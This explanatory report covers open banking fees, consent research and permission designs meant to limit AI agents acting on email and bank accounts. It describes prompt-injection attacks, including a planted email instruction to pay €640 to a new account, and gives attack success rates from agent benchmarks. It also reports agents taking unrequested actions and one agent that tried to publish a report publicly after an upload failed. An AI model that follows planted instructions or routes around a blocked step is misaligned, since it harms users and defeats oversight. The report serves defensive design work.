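JPMorgan told aggregators in 2025 that they would have to pay for its customers' data, with the highest prices for firms focused on payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of its reasons was the number of requests made under a permission the customer gave once, at signup, and not prompted by anything the customer was doing at the time. Such background traffic appears to be normal in the UK too. But the CFPB's rule already let banks set reasonable limits on how often a provider could request data, so a bank could have reduced the traffic without charging for it.

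More broadly, banks argue that secure interfaces cost money and that companies in other industries charge for theirs. If access is free, a bank's other customers help pay for it, including those who never connect an app. The CFPB raised that issue in its August 2025 notice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*, the agency had already conceded in court that it was wrong not to consider a "reasonable fee".

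Fintech groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue that the statute prohibits such charges and that fees would harm competition and choice. American Banker's *Open banking requires low or no cost access to customer data* compares an app that gathers data from several banks to a driver crossing a chain of toll bridges. Each bank is the only source of its customers' records, so an app can't shop around. The largest banks could block the whole system by setting a high enough price.

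Small fees would add up quickly for an AI agent. Suppose an agent watches four accounts and makes five requests a day to each, or 600 a month. If banks charged a hypothetical one cent per request, the agent's maker would pay $6 a month per user just to monitor the accounts. At a tenth of a cent, it would pay 60 cents, which a subscription could easily cover.

The two sides are partly talking about different costs. Sending one more balance costs a bank almost nothing, as the critics of fees say, but building the interfaces cost large EU banks millions of euros each. A fee equal to the cost of one request would recover almost none of that. Banks that set their fees freely could recover far more, because they have no competitors for their customers' data. The CFPB asked whether it should cap fees. A cap would limit banks' pricing power, but regulators would have to judge what an efficient interface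 costs, and the EU's experience suggests banks' own figures run high.

JPMorgan also has a commercial reason to discourage payment firms, since it earns money when customers pay by card. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the higher prices for payment firms may be meant to limit payments made directly from accounts. JPMorgan and the Bank Policy Institute say that such payments may protect consumers less than card payments do. That concern is reasonable, but a fee does not protect a customer whose payment goes wrong.

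In September 2025 JPMorgan and Plaid, the aggregator that Meta's Muse uses to link accounts, announced an agreement under which Plaid will pay the bank. They didn't publish the terms, but said that Plaid's existing customer agreements and prices would not change. The deal shows that the largest bank can get an aggregator to pay. It isn't yet clear whether the cost will reach consumers, or whether smaller aggregators could get similar terms.

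The CFPB may decide in the banks' favour. PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees* based its headline on a notice posted by the White House review office. The proposal is not public, so the size of any fee and whether it would be capped are unknown.

### Who may act for the customer

The CFPB's question about the word "representative" could matter more for AI agents than the fees. In the Act, "agent" means a person or firm with legal authority to act for someone, not software. An AI agent's maker would therefore probably need to qualify as the user's representative, or work through a company that does.

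Under the 2024 rule, the maker could easily qualify by giving the user the document, making the required promises and getting a signature. The banks argue that Congress meant a narrower definition, which excludes commercial firms that lack a relationship of special trust with the customer. In August 2025 the CFPB asked whether a representative must be a fiduciary, someone with legal duties such as care, loyalty, good faith and confidentiality towards the person they act for.

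A duty of loyalty would be valuable in an agent. If a user asked an agent to find a better savings account and the agent's maker earned a commission from one bank, a loyal representative could not quietly steer the user there. But many budgeting apps and AI companies don't accept such duties today, and a strict reading could remove their customers' legal right to share data with them. A customer's bank could then refuse the agent or set its own conditions. The CFPB asked how far a fiduciary requirement would limit customers' ability to move their data and fintechs' ability to compete.

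An agent's maker might argue instead that the software is only a tool and that the user is making the request. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in the Perplexity case, but only under the anti-hacking law. A bank could still object to software that uses the customer's login. It is unknown whether the CFPB's new proposal adopts a fiduciary test.

### What grew without a rule

American law lets customers share their bank data, but no rule in force makes banks cooperate. Financial companies generally must give customers notice and a chance to refuse before passing private information to outsiders, unless the customer asks them to share it. Aggregators built their business on that exception, at first mostly by screen scraping and increasingly through interfaces, which are most common at larger banks.

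The main common standard comes from the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body. In January 2025 the CFPB recognised it as a standard-setter for five years, according to Banq's *Section 1033 Status Tracker*. Under the rule, following a recognised body's standard would have helped a bank show that, for example, its limits on the frequency of requests were reasonable. While the rule is suspended, this gives banks little incentive to follow the standard. In November 2026 Canada named FDX as the technical standards authority for its own open banking system, according to *Canada gives open banking its rulebook as FDX becomes technical standards authority* (Sandle, 2026). Canada's system will start with access to data, and the power to act on accounts is expected later.

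A shared standard makes connections cheaper to build, but it doesn't oblige a bank to connect. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* found in April 2026 that many institutions had gone ahead with aggregators while others had stalled their plans. The difference between the suspended rule and the present system is clearest in what a bank may decide:

| Decision | Under the 2024 rule | Without it |
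|---|---|---|
| Whether to share data | Required, unless the bank is small or has a valid ground for refusal, such as security | The bank's choice |
| Price | Free | Negotiated, often in private |
| Which providers get in | Any that complete the consent procedure | Those the bank accepts, directly or through an aggregator |
| How long access lasts | One year, then a new signature | Set by the firms' own terms |
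| Other uses of the data | No advertising, cross-selling or sale | Set by contracts and general privacy law |

Banks used this discretion when they blocked agents in October 2026. JPMorgan still supports a safer route through open banking providers, but the bank negotiates the terms of that access and can change them.

New York may restore some of the duties. Bills introduced there in March 2026 would ban access fees, extend the right to small businesses and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. They would also apply to banks outside the state that serve New York residents. Both bills were still in committee in October. A bank with customers in several states could face different rules in each.

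## Do detailed permissions give people real control?

A law requiring banks or mail providers to offer finer permissions is based on the assumption that customers will read them, understand them and keep them up to date, but most of the evidence suggests that they won't. People forget which apps can read their accounts, and they approve almost everything an AI agent asks to do. Detailed permissions can still protect people, mainly when they set a limit once and the bank or platform enforces it without asking again.

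### What people understand when they share bank data

Just before UK open banking began, a London School of Economics team spoke to 50 people who already let an outside app or service see their bank accounts (Whitley and Pujadas, 2018, *Report on a study of how consumers currently consent*). Of these, 27 hadn't read the app's terms. One insisted that he wouldn't share his financial data, although the app he used depended on it.

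In one study, reading an app's terms didn't help people much. Researchers showed 191 smartphone users an extract and tested them on three points, letting them look back at the text. Only 17% correctly answered whether the company guaranteed the app's safety. Among those who reread the text before answering, 7% got it right, perhaps because the people who went back were the most confused.

Open banking's permission screens are shorter than those legal terms. Australia tested similar screens for its own data-sharing scheme. The Data Standards Body's *Consent Review Research Report (Q3 2022, R1-3)* (2023) covers interviews, surveys and trials of a mock budgeting service with 290 people. Most could work out why the service needed each kind of data. Few mentioned choosing which data to share, though many said they wanted that choice when interviewers asked. But the service couldn't run without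 some of the data, so people had to tick the boxes for that data before they could continue. The report calls this a false choice, and removing the boxes didn't meaningfully reduce people's engagement with the information.

In other Australian tests, people remembered that they were sharing data for a limited time but not that the limit was 12 months, according to the Data Standards Body.

Many people also misunderstand how to end access. Some people Whitley and Pujadas interviewed for their LSE research thought they withdrew consent when they stopped using the app. The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large American banks, has surveyed people on the same subject. In 2019, only 21% of respondents knew that apps can reach their data until they revoke access, Banking Dive reported. In 2021, 77% were largely unaware that apps keep access after the user deletes them, according to Auto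 Remarketing's *TCH study examines consumers’ lack of clarity over how fintech apps function*. Banks have an interest in showing that their competitors' customers are confused, but the LSE interviews also found confusion.

Clearer explanations may not change what people agree to. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which some participants could accept a privacy policy whatever they scored on a quiz about it. Of those who understood the policy, 96.9% accepted it, compared with 97.3% of those who didn't.

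Dashboards are meant to let people correct such decisions later. UK providers must offer one, and Open Banking advises them to make it easy to find. There appear to be no published figures on how many open banking customers look at a dashboard or use it to revoke access. The closest evidence comes from Google accounts.

### Phone apps and Google accounts

Phones had a similar problem in the 2010s. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that a third of the Android apps examined had more permissions than they needed, and that 80% of users surveyed wanted to deny at least one. Phones later began asking for permission when an app first needed something, instead of when the user installed it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that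 this works because an ordinary app needs only a handful of things. An agent may need many more in a single task.

Balash and colleagues also asked 214 people to install a browser extension that read the list of outside apps connected to their Google accounts, so the researchers could compare the list with what people remembered. Of these, 143 had at least one connected app besides services they only signed in to with Google. A third of the 143 couldn't remember authorising at least one of the apps the researchers showed them, and about half hadn't known that at least one of those apps could reach their account data. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access.

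Google already had a page for reviewing and removing these apps, but 80% of the people with apps rarely or never reviewed them. Once the study had taken them to the page, 43% wanted to remove at least one, though the researchers didn't check whether they did. A dashboard can therefore be useful to people who open it, but most don't open it unprompted.

The same 214 people said they wanted far more control than this, although what people say they want is a poor guide to the controls they will maintain. About 89% wanted to mark particular emails, contacts or events as off limits to apps, and 53% wanted apps to ask every time they used the account.

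Developers can also leave finer permissions unused. Google announced more detailed account permissions in 2018, but in September 2021 popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still asked users to accept everything or nothing.

### How people approve an agent's actions

The best data on approving agents comes from programming, where agents have asked for permission most often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

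The exact figure is open to doubt because Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. But software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

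Programmers choose broad permissions, even though they understand the technology and have narrower options. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. Claude Code also lets users write narrow rules, such as allowing one specific command. About half of active users have written rules, but many of these effectively allow any command.

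Turning prompts off can do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that failures of user review were a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files.

Ordinary consumers did better than the testers, though in an easier test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. Another used software that allowed routine actions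 and asked about the rest. A third wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How people set permissions | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Software asks about some actions | 10 | 54% | 120 seconds |
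| Write own rules in advance | 11 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Writing rules gave the weakest protection because people mostly didn't decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions when prompted. All the attempts to read private data in the test were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it. Some people also approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

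People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor measure of protection. The study used no real money or data, and its four categories were very broad. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, but the result was similar in the original sample.

### Forty steps a day

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps a day in someone's email and bank accounts. Each approval took about eight seconds in Yan's study, so approving every step would take just over five minutes a day. Over a year, that is 14,600 approvals and about 32 hours.

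Suppose, for illustration, that one step in a thousand is harmful, or about 15 a year. A user as careless as Anthropic's testers would stop two, and one as careful as Yan's first group would stop nine. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's test were unrequested, while this user would go weeks between harmful steps.

The alternative is one standing permission that limits payees, amounts and the messages the agent may read. If 38 of the 40 daily steps fall within the limits and 10 of the 15 harmful steps fall outside them, the result depends heavily on what happens to steps outside the limits.

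| | Approve every step | Standing permission, ask about the rest | Standing permission, refuse the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts a year | 14,600 | 730 | None |
| Time a year, after setup | 32 hours | 1.6 hours | None |
| Harmful steps stopped, out of 15 | 2 to 9 | About 3 | 10 |
| Useful steps refused by the limits | None | None | About 720 |

The middle column assumes that the user approves two-thirds of the harmful requests, as Yan's rule-writers did. That share could be too high, because someone who gets two prompts a day instead of 40 might pay more attention. Refusing every request outside the limits gives the most protection, but it also blocks about two useful steps a day until the user widens the limits or gives up on the agent. Under every setting, the five harmful steps inside the limits go through unless somebody notices them.

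### Ways to ask people less

Safe defaults would help people who never change a setting. Balash and colleagues suggest ending an app's access after a period of disuse. Their data supports this because people who had used an app in the past month had almost six times the odds of wanting to keep it. Unlike the EU's old 90-day check, such a rule would mostly cut off apps people no longer want. For an agent, "use" would have to mean the user's own activity, since a forgotten agent may keep checking the user's account every night. There is little direct evidence on how people respond to narrow defaults for consumer agents.

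Standard bundles would replace a long list of permissions with one choice. In the Australian tests, people understood just as well when a single step allowed an app both to collect data and to use it. But bundles can easily be too broad. In Yan's study, "spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had asked for and the lounge pass they hadn't. In India, 225 million people use a system for sharing financial data. Ashwini Kumar Tewari, a managing director of the State Bank of India, has objected that one consent covers all financial products and that most customers don't read the details, according to Rediff's *SBI MD*. A bundle for one task, such as paying a particular company's bills, avoids much of this problem, but neither the Australian tests nor Yan's study included one.

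Agents could also ask only about risky or irreversible steps. Yan's second group comes close to testing this. The software asked the user about all seven unrequested actions while cutting prompts from 18 to 10, so it asked at the right moments. Users still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. People may judge better when they see a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections will reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern. Still, deciding whether to approve a list of this month's bills is easier than judging each click that leads to a payment.

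The most ambitious proposal is software that chooses the narrowest permission for the user. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which data an agent should share in various situations, then built a model to predict their choices. It was right 85% of the time, and 94% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. At 85% accuracy, software making 40 decisions a day would get about six wrong. Participants also often shared too much or too little, so a model trained on their choices may learn their mistakes.

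*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a more cautious design, ConLeash, which reuses an earlier approval only for requests within the same boundaries. Its user study had 16 participants, too few to show much about how the public would use it. Yan tried another method, using a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories based on their descriptions. Under "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and Yan concluded that it wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

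Software is much better than tired people at spotting dangerous actions. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the check on, though the attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model. When Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check directly, the check still missed 7% of the attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it.

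### Limits that hold without attention

An approval prompt protects someone only if they read it carefully when it appears. A £120 monthly cap enforced by a bank protects customers even when they aren't paying attention. Anthropic's automated check also works without the user's attention, but it estimates whether an action is dangerous and sometimes gets it wrong, whereas the bank only has to compare a payment with the cap.

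UK customers make millions of capped sweeping payments each month, which shows that such limits can work for large numbers of people. The payment totals don't show how many customers read or changed their caps, but the banks had to enforce the caps either way.

Regulators can also protect people who don't read the terms. Whitley and Pujadas found that many customers ignored them because they assumed the law already protected them. When they presented this to the UK regulator's consumer panel, it emerged that some open banking firms were subject to weaker rules. The regulator strengthened its rules in 2019, and the change applied to more than five million customers, according to LSE.

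Strict limits take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the sandbox, which restricts what an agent can reach, "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits also don't guarantee that an agent does only what its user wants. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within their permissions and still do more than anyone had asked. Similarly, the agent in the electricity example could pay an invented £30 late fee without exceeding its monthly cap.

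An agent may also try another way to finish a task when its first attempt fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Similarly, a cap on bank transfers would not limit an agent's total spending if the agent could also use a card saved on a shopping site.

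Someone still has to choose each limit at the start. Yan suggests building rules from what people actually do, so that after several approved payments to the electricity company, the software would offer a rule for that company and keep asking about new payees. This is easier than deciding about "spending money" in the abstract, though nobody has yet shown that people would choose better limits this way. An agent's maker also has a reason to suggest generous limits, because a refused payment looks like a fault in its product. If a user accepts a suggested cap of £1,000 a month for an £84 bill, the bank will enforce the cap but still allow almost any payment the agent is likely to try to make to that payee.

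## What would a permission fit for an AI agent contain, and what could it prevent?

A permission fit for an AI agent would identify the agent and its user, and limit the data, actions, amounts, payees, duration and number of uses. It would also specify whether the agent may pass the task on, how the user can end the permission, and what records the bank or mail provider keeps. Technical standards cover many of these limits, but no widely used system appears to combine them all. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, limits enforced outside the AI model stopped nearly all the planted instructions that researchers tried. These limits can't stop a harmful act that stays within them, or an agent that uses the customer's own login.

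### The electricity-bill permission, field by field

Suppose the user wants the agent to pay the electricity bill every month without asking. The agent needs one permission from the mail provider to read the bill and another from the bank to pay it.

| Field | Mail permission | Bank permission |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's own identifier and its maker's name | The same |
| User | The owner of the mailbox | The owner of the account |
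| Data | Messages from the electricity company in the past 35 days | The balance, and past payments to the company |
| Action | Read | Read; start a payment |
| Amount | None | At most €120 per payment |
| Payee | None | The company's account, taken from the payment history, with the user's customer number as the reference |
| Expiry | One year | One year |
| Number of uses | 10 messages a month | One payment a month |
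| Passing it on | Not allowed | The payment step only, to one other agent |
| Revocation | Ends every token issued under the permission | The same |
| Log | Every message opened or refused | Every request, including refused ones |

The agent and the user need separate entries, or the bank's records can't show both who made a payment and on whose instructions. Fisher and Galluzzo argue in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST, that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the person or system operating them. Some in the industry disagree, according to a July 2026 summary by the Financial Data Exchange (FDX, 2026). They held that contracts with the agent's maker already settle who is accountable, because an agent has no independent standing.

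A single payment needs tighter limits than the year-long permission it falls under. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate between an agent and its tools that issues a fresh token for each action it approves. Under its sample rule for sending money, the agent must already have obtained a token for checking the balance and must give an approved purpose, such as paying a bill. It can then use the payment token once, within 30 seconds. A thief would therefore have only seconds to use a stolen payment token, whereas a stolen year-long token could work for months.

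The gate also checks where the agent got the payee's account number. It refuses the payment if the number appeared only in untrusted text, such as the body of an email, but the payment can go ahead if the user typed the number into the request. This check is more flexible than a fixed list of payees, but someone has to correctly label which sources the gate may trust.

The sample rule has no maximum amount, and the language Suresh and Gao designed for writing such rules has no field for one. If the agent misread a decimal point and tried to pay €840 instead of €84, the payment would pass every check in the sample. The UK's capped payments have the opposite gap, limiting amounts but not the number of payments, so the bill needs both kinds of limit.

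Logging refusals helps to detect an agent that someone has misled, because such an agent often tries several forbidden actions in a row. Suresh and Gao's system gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with each refusal. After two refusals the agent can no longer change anything, and after three it loses all access. This can be harsh on honest mistakes. The sample payment rule requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single refusal, which cuts the score to 0.56, would stop the agent paying bills. It would then need 79 normal actions to return to 0.8 at the default recovery rate.

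### Writing the limits into a standard request

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth by Lodderstedt and colleagues, could carry most of the bank permission. Each request has a type, such as a payment, that determines which fields it may contain. A bank could define a type for recurring bills with fields for the payee, the reference, the maximum and the number of payments. The bank must refuse a request containing a field it doesn't recognise, so its software can't silently ignore a limit.

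The agent's maker could also hold the yearly permission and ask the bank for a token covering only this month's €84 payment. The bank then has to decide whether the new request covers less than the user approved. A person can easily see that it does, but the standard has no general method for comparing two requests, so developers must write the comparison for each type of request.

The standard leaves the types to whoever designs each interface. One bank might call the maximum a "limit" and another a "ceiling", and agents don't yet have a standard way to look up what a bank accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft from an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way for programs to discover the available types and learn which details are missing when a bank refuses a request. Without something like this, an agent maker has to read each bank's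 documentation, as providers did under the EU's first open banking rules.

Nordic APIs sketches a request that combines fixed fields with a written instruction, such as "move money to savings when the current account holds more than £5,000". The bank can reliably check the accounts named in the request, but it would need a language model, whose output can vary, to interpret the written instruction. Nordic APIs accepts that a real design would need to specify more of the behaviour in fixed fields.

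### Permissions in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach services through connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, so its rules matter as much as the bank's. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Connectors that run on the user's computer should normally get their credentials from the computer's settings instead of following these rules. Connectors reached over the web should follow a version of OAuth with ordinary scopes, such as permission to read files. The core text doesn't adopt Rich Authorization Requests, so it has no standard way to express a limit such as "€120 to this payee", though a developer can still write one into a connector.

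The protocol does prevent one kind of misuse. Each token names the connector it is for, and connectors must reject tokens issued for any other connector. A token that leaks from the mail connector therefore can't be used to access the bank account.

The protocol's way of adding permissions is less suited to an agent that does many tasks. When a request fails because the token's scope is too narrow, the agent's software should ask for a new token that covers the missing scope and every scope it requested before. An agent that starts by reading a balance and later needs to pay a bill ends up with a token for both. After a few months of varied tasks, it could hold nearly every permission the connector offers, unless some expire or the user removes them.

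The Agentic AI Foundation points out a related weakness in OAuth itself. The user consents once, at the start, and the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later.

### Tokens that the holder can only narrow

With many ordinary signed tokens, an agent that passes part of a task to another agent has to hand over the whole token. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) gives the example of a token covering both project files and personnel records. If the second agent needs only the project files, it gets the personnel records too.

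OAuth allows an agent to go back and exchange its token for a narrower one, but the token's holder can't narrow it alone, as Prakash (2026) notes in *AIP*. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper, considers such exchanges suited to systems with one central authority. For looser networks, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that the holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The best-known design is the macaroon, which works as follows:

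1. The bank takes a secret key that only it knows and computes a signature for the permission: s₀ = H(key, permission), where H is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
2. The user's agent adds a limit, such as "payment step only", and computes a new signature from the old one: s₁ = H(s₀, limit).
3. It passes on the permission, the limit and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
4. The payments agent can add further limits in the same way. It can't remove one, because it would need s₀, which it can't work out from s₁.
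5. When the payments agent presents the token, the bank repeats the calculation from its secret key and checks every limit.

Suresh and Gao use a different kind of signature but a similar rule. The receiving agent gets permission for the same action on the same resource, with no more uses and no later expiry than the agent that passed it on had. The number of times agents can pass the permission on must also fall at each step. If the user allows the bill payment to pass to one other agent, that agent can't pass it any further.

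Even when each token is narrow, the total can exceed the user's limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item, which passes the task to two others with permission to buy one item each. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Similarly, two payments agents could each send €84 for the electricity bill. The bank can prevent this by counting all payments against the original permission instead of counting them separately for each token. It must also check and reserve the month's single payment in one step, or it might approve two requests that arrive together.

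A request that times out causes the same problem, because the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through, and the user might pay twice if it tries again. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so that the bank can recognise a repeat. They add that agents complicate this familiar fix, since an agent may respond to a failure by changing the amount, splitting the payment or choosing another tool, which would look to the bank like a new request.

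Some systems keep such counts for a whole working session. In Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026), the system records what an agent has done and how much of its budget remains, then refuses prohibited combinations of actions. As with the bank's payment count, the guarantee holds only if the system decides requests one at a time.

Revocation has to reach every agent that received part of the permission. Suresh and Gao's gate checks the whole chain each time an agent presents a token, so revoking the original permission stops every permission derived from it. But revocation can't take back an email that an agent has read or cancel a payment the bank has already sent. FDX's *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026) adds that an agent may have absorbed months of transactions into its stored memory, where they are harder to find and delete than ordinary database records.

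### What is in use and what is still a proposal

| Part of the permission | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Payee, maximum per payment and maximum per period | In use in UK open banking, mostly for customers' own accounts |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published standard, in use in several open finance systems |
| Looking up which detailed permissions a bank accepts | Draft |
| Model Context Protocol authorisation | Published, optional, based on ordinary scopes |
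| Exchanging a token for a narrower one | Published OAuth standard |
| Macaroons and similar tokens for AI agents | Existing token designs; the agent systems are research prototypes |
| Checking where a payee came from | Research prototypes |
| Standard identity for consumers' agents | Early work |
| Detailed agent permissions in FDX's standard | Proposal |

NIST is still consulting on agent identity. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked in February how organisations should identify agents and issue, update and revoke the agents' keys. It received more than 600 responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible solutions. The work focuses on businesses. Fisher and Galluzzo consider consumer agents harder because a company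 has little control over the identity of an agent its customer brings.

FDX has described three roles that agents play:

- An agent works through the bank's interface, using credentials that the bank issued to a known firm.
- An agent manages the user's consents, for example by renewing a budgeting app's access each year.
- An agent logs in with the user's own password and reads the pages meant for people.

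An agent that can manage consents could undo every limit in the bill permission. In FDX's example, an assistant renews an app's access after a year without asking the user, then approves the app's request for access to investment accounts too. An expiry date doesn't protect the user if the agent can extend it. The permission therefore also needs a rule that the agent may reduce or end its own access, but only the user, authenticating with the bank, may widen or renew it.

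FDX defines scopes for groups of data, which is coarser than the bill needs. By July 2026 its members had listed finer access controls, agent identity and a framework for limited delegation as possible changes. Most banks and other data providers in North America also haven't built a way for outside firms to act on accounts, except through individual partnerships, so the payment half of the permission couldn't be used there.

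### An attack that the permission blocks

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email tells the agent that the electricity company has a new bank account and that the user must pay €640 at once. The misled agent asks the bank to send the money.

The bank refuses because the payee is wrong, and it would refuse even if the payee were right because the amount is over €120. If the agent then tries to forward the user's bank statements to the sender, the mail provider refuses because the permission only lets the agent read mail.

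### How well such limits work in tests

Researchers usually test these defences in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Some runs include planted instructions. They count how often the agent follows these instructions and how often it finishes the user's task.

Suresh and Gao wrote rules for each setting before the tests, then compared agents with and without their gate in 949 runs with attacks. In the simplest alternative, a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to make available before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports this method's results on 76 tasks. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares it with a new gate on banking tasks only, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) covers a strict list of approved payees.

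| Limits tested | Model running the agent | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the limits | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Gao's gate | GPT-4o | 45.6%, then 5.1% | −3.1 |
| Suresh and Gao's gate | GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, then 0% | −7.2 |
| Model chooses the tools, 76 tasks | GPT-4o | Over 40%, then 6.5% | +2.6 |
| Model chooses the tools, banking only | DeepSeek | 4.3%, then 0% | −61.6 |
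| Gate in *The Same Zero*, banking only | DeepSeek | 4.3%, then 0.5% | −6.9 |
| List of approved payees, banking only | Two 2026 models | 0%, then 0% | −20 |

The losses in the DeepSeek rows come from runs with attacks, and those in the other rows from runs without them. The rows also come from different task sets, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

Choosing the tools in advance did not hurt the agent's performance in one test but made it nearly useless in another. The tests used different models and tasks, and either could explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a banking task often begins with reading a file or a bill, and nobody can tell which tools the task requires until the agent has read it. The approved-payee result comes from only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, but the loss clearly occurred because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, which would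 also happen in real life.

How much useful work a permission blocks also depends on who writes it. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rules for each tool call and revises them as the agent works. When Suresh and Gao ran Progent with GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent finished 68% of tasks, compared with 78% under their own hand-written rules. The model's rules often allowed only values it had anticipated. When Muruaga compared his system with Progent using hand-written rules, the two performed almost the same. Both stopped every attack, and with either one, agents finished about 59% of banking tasks while under attack. But the researchers who wrote rules by hand knew what the tasks would be. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs from the task descriptions, so an ordinary user's permissions would probably fit less well and block more useful work.

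Some recent models resist the standard attacks even without permission limits. Both models in *aiAuthZ* ignored every planted instruction. But this resistance doesn't seem to hold up against better attacks, so strict permissions may still be necessary. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks against each defence. The standard attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time overall, and a filter that screens for suspicious text cut that to zero. AutoDojo's attacks got through the same filter 13.2% of the time in banking. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks on four models succeeded in 79% to 91% of cases on average, depending on how the agent planned its work.

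Suresh and Gao haven't yet tested their gate against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker can reword an instruction until a text filter misses it, but rewording won't change an account number that the bank compares with the approved one. The attacker would do better to look for a harmful action that the permission allows.

AutoDojo's results also suggest that a specific request, such as "pay this month's electricity bill", is safer than an open-ended one, such as "deal with my post", even before any permission applies. In banking tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 14% when the user specified the task fully.

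### Harm inside the limits

The permission would still allow a forged bill for €118, just as the UK's capped payments would allow an invented late fee, but the money would at least go to the right company. The bank permission fixes the customer number as well as the payee, because a utility uses the payment reference to decide whose bill a payment settles. If the agent copied the reference from a forged email, the user's €84 could pay a stranger's bill. The sample payment request in Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard already has a field for the reference.

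Some attacks involve no forbidden action and aim only to change what the agent tells its user, which no permission at the bank can check. When GPT-4o ran with Suresh and Gao's gate, some of the attacks that still succeeded were of this kind. A misled agent might report that a bill is unpaid or recommend a particular tariff, and the user might then act on it.

An agent can also do harm by repeating a harmless action too often. FDX gives the example of an agent that has permission to read a current account and downloads its full history every five minutes. All 288 downloads a day would be within its permission. The EU's limit of four unattended requests a day would stop this, which is a good argument for limiting how often agents can read data, as well as how often they can make payments.

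### Harmless permissions that combine into a leak

Suppose the user, who lets the agent read bank transactions for budgeting, later lets it post to a shared family calendar for planning. If the agent is misled, it could then copy the user's salary and medical payments into a calendar that other people can read. Neither the bank nor the calendar service would see the agent exceed its permissions. *AGATE* (2026) describes this kind of attack, in which the individual operations can be legitimate while their order and details cause the harm.

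One remedy is to forbid certain pairs of permissions. Suresh and Gao's system prevents an agent from holding both permissions in such a pair at once, and a separate tool checks a set of rules for dangerous pairs before anyone uses those rules. For a customer service agent with eight permissions, the tool examined all 28 pairs and found six that the rules prohibited. It also found that two rules conflicted, so the agent could never use its permission to delete a customer's record.

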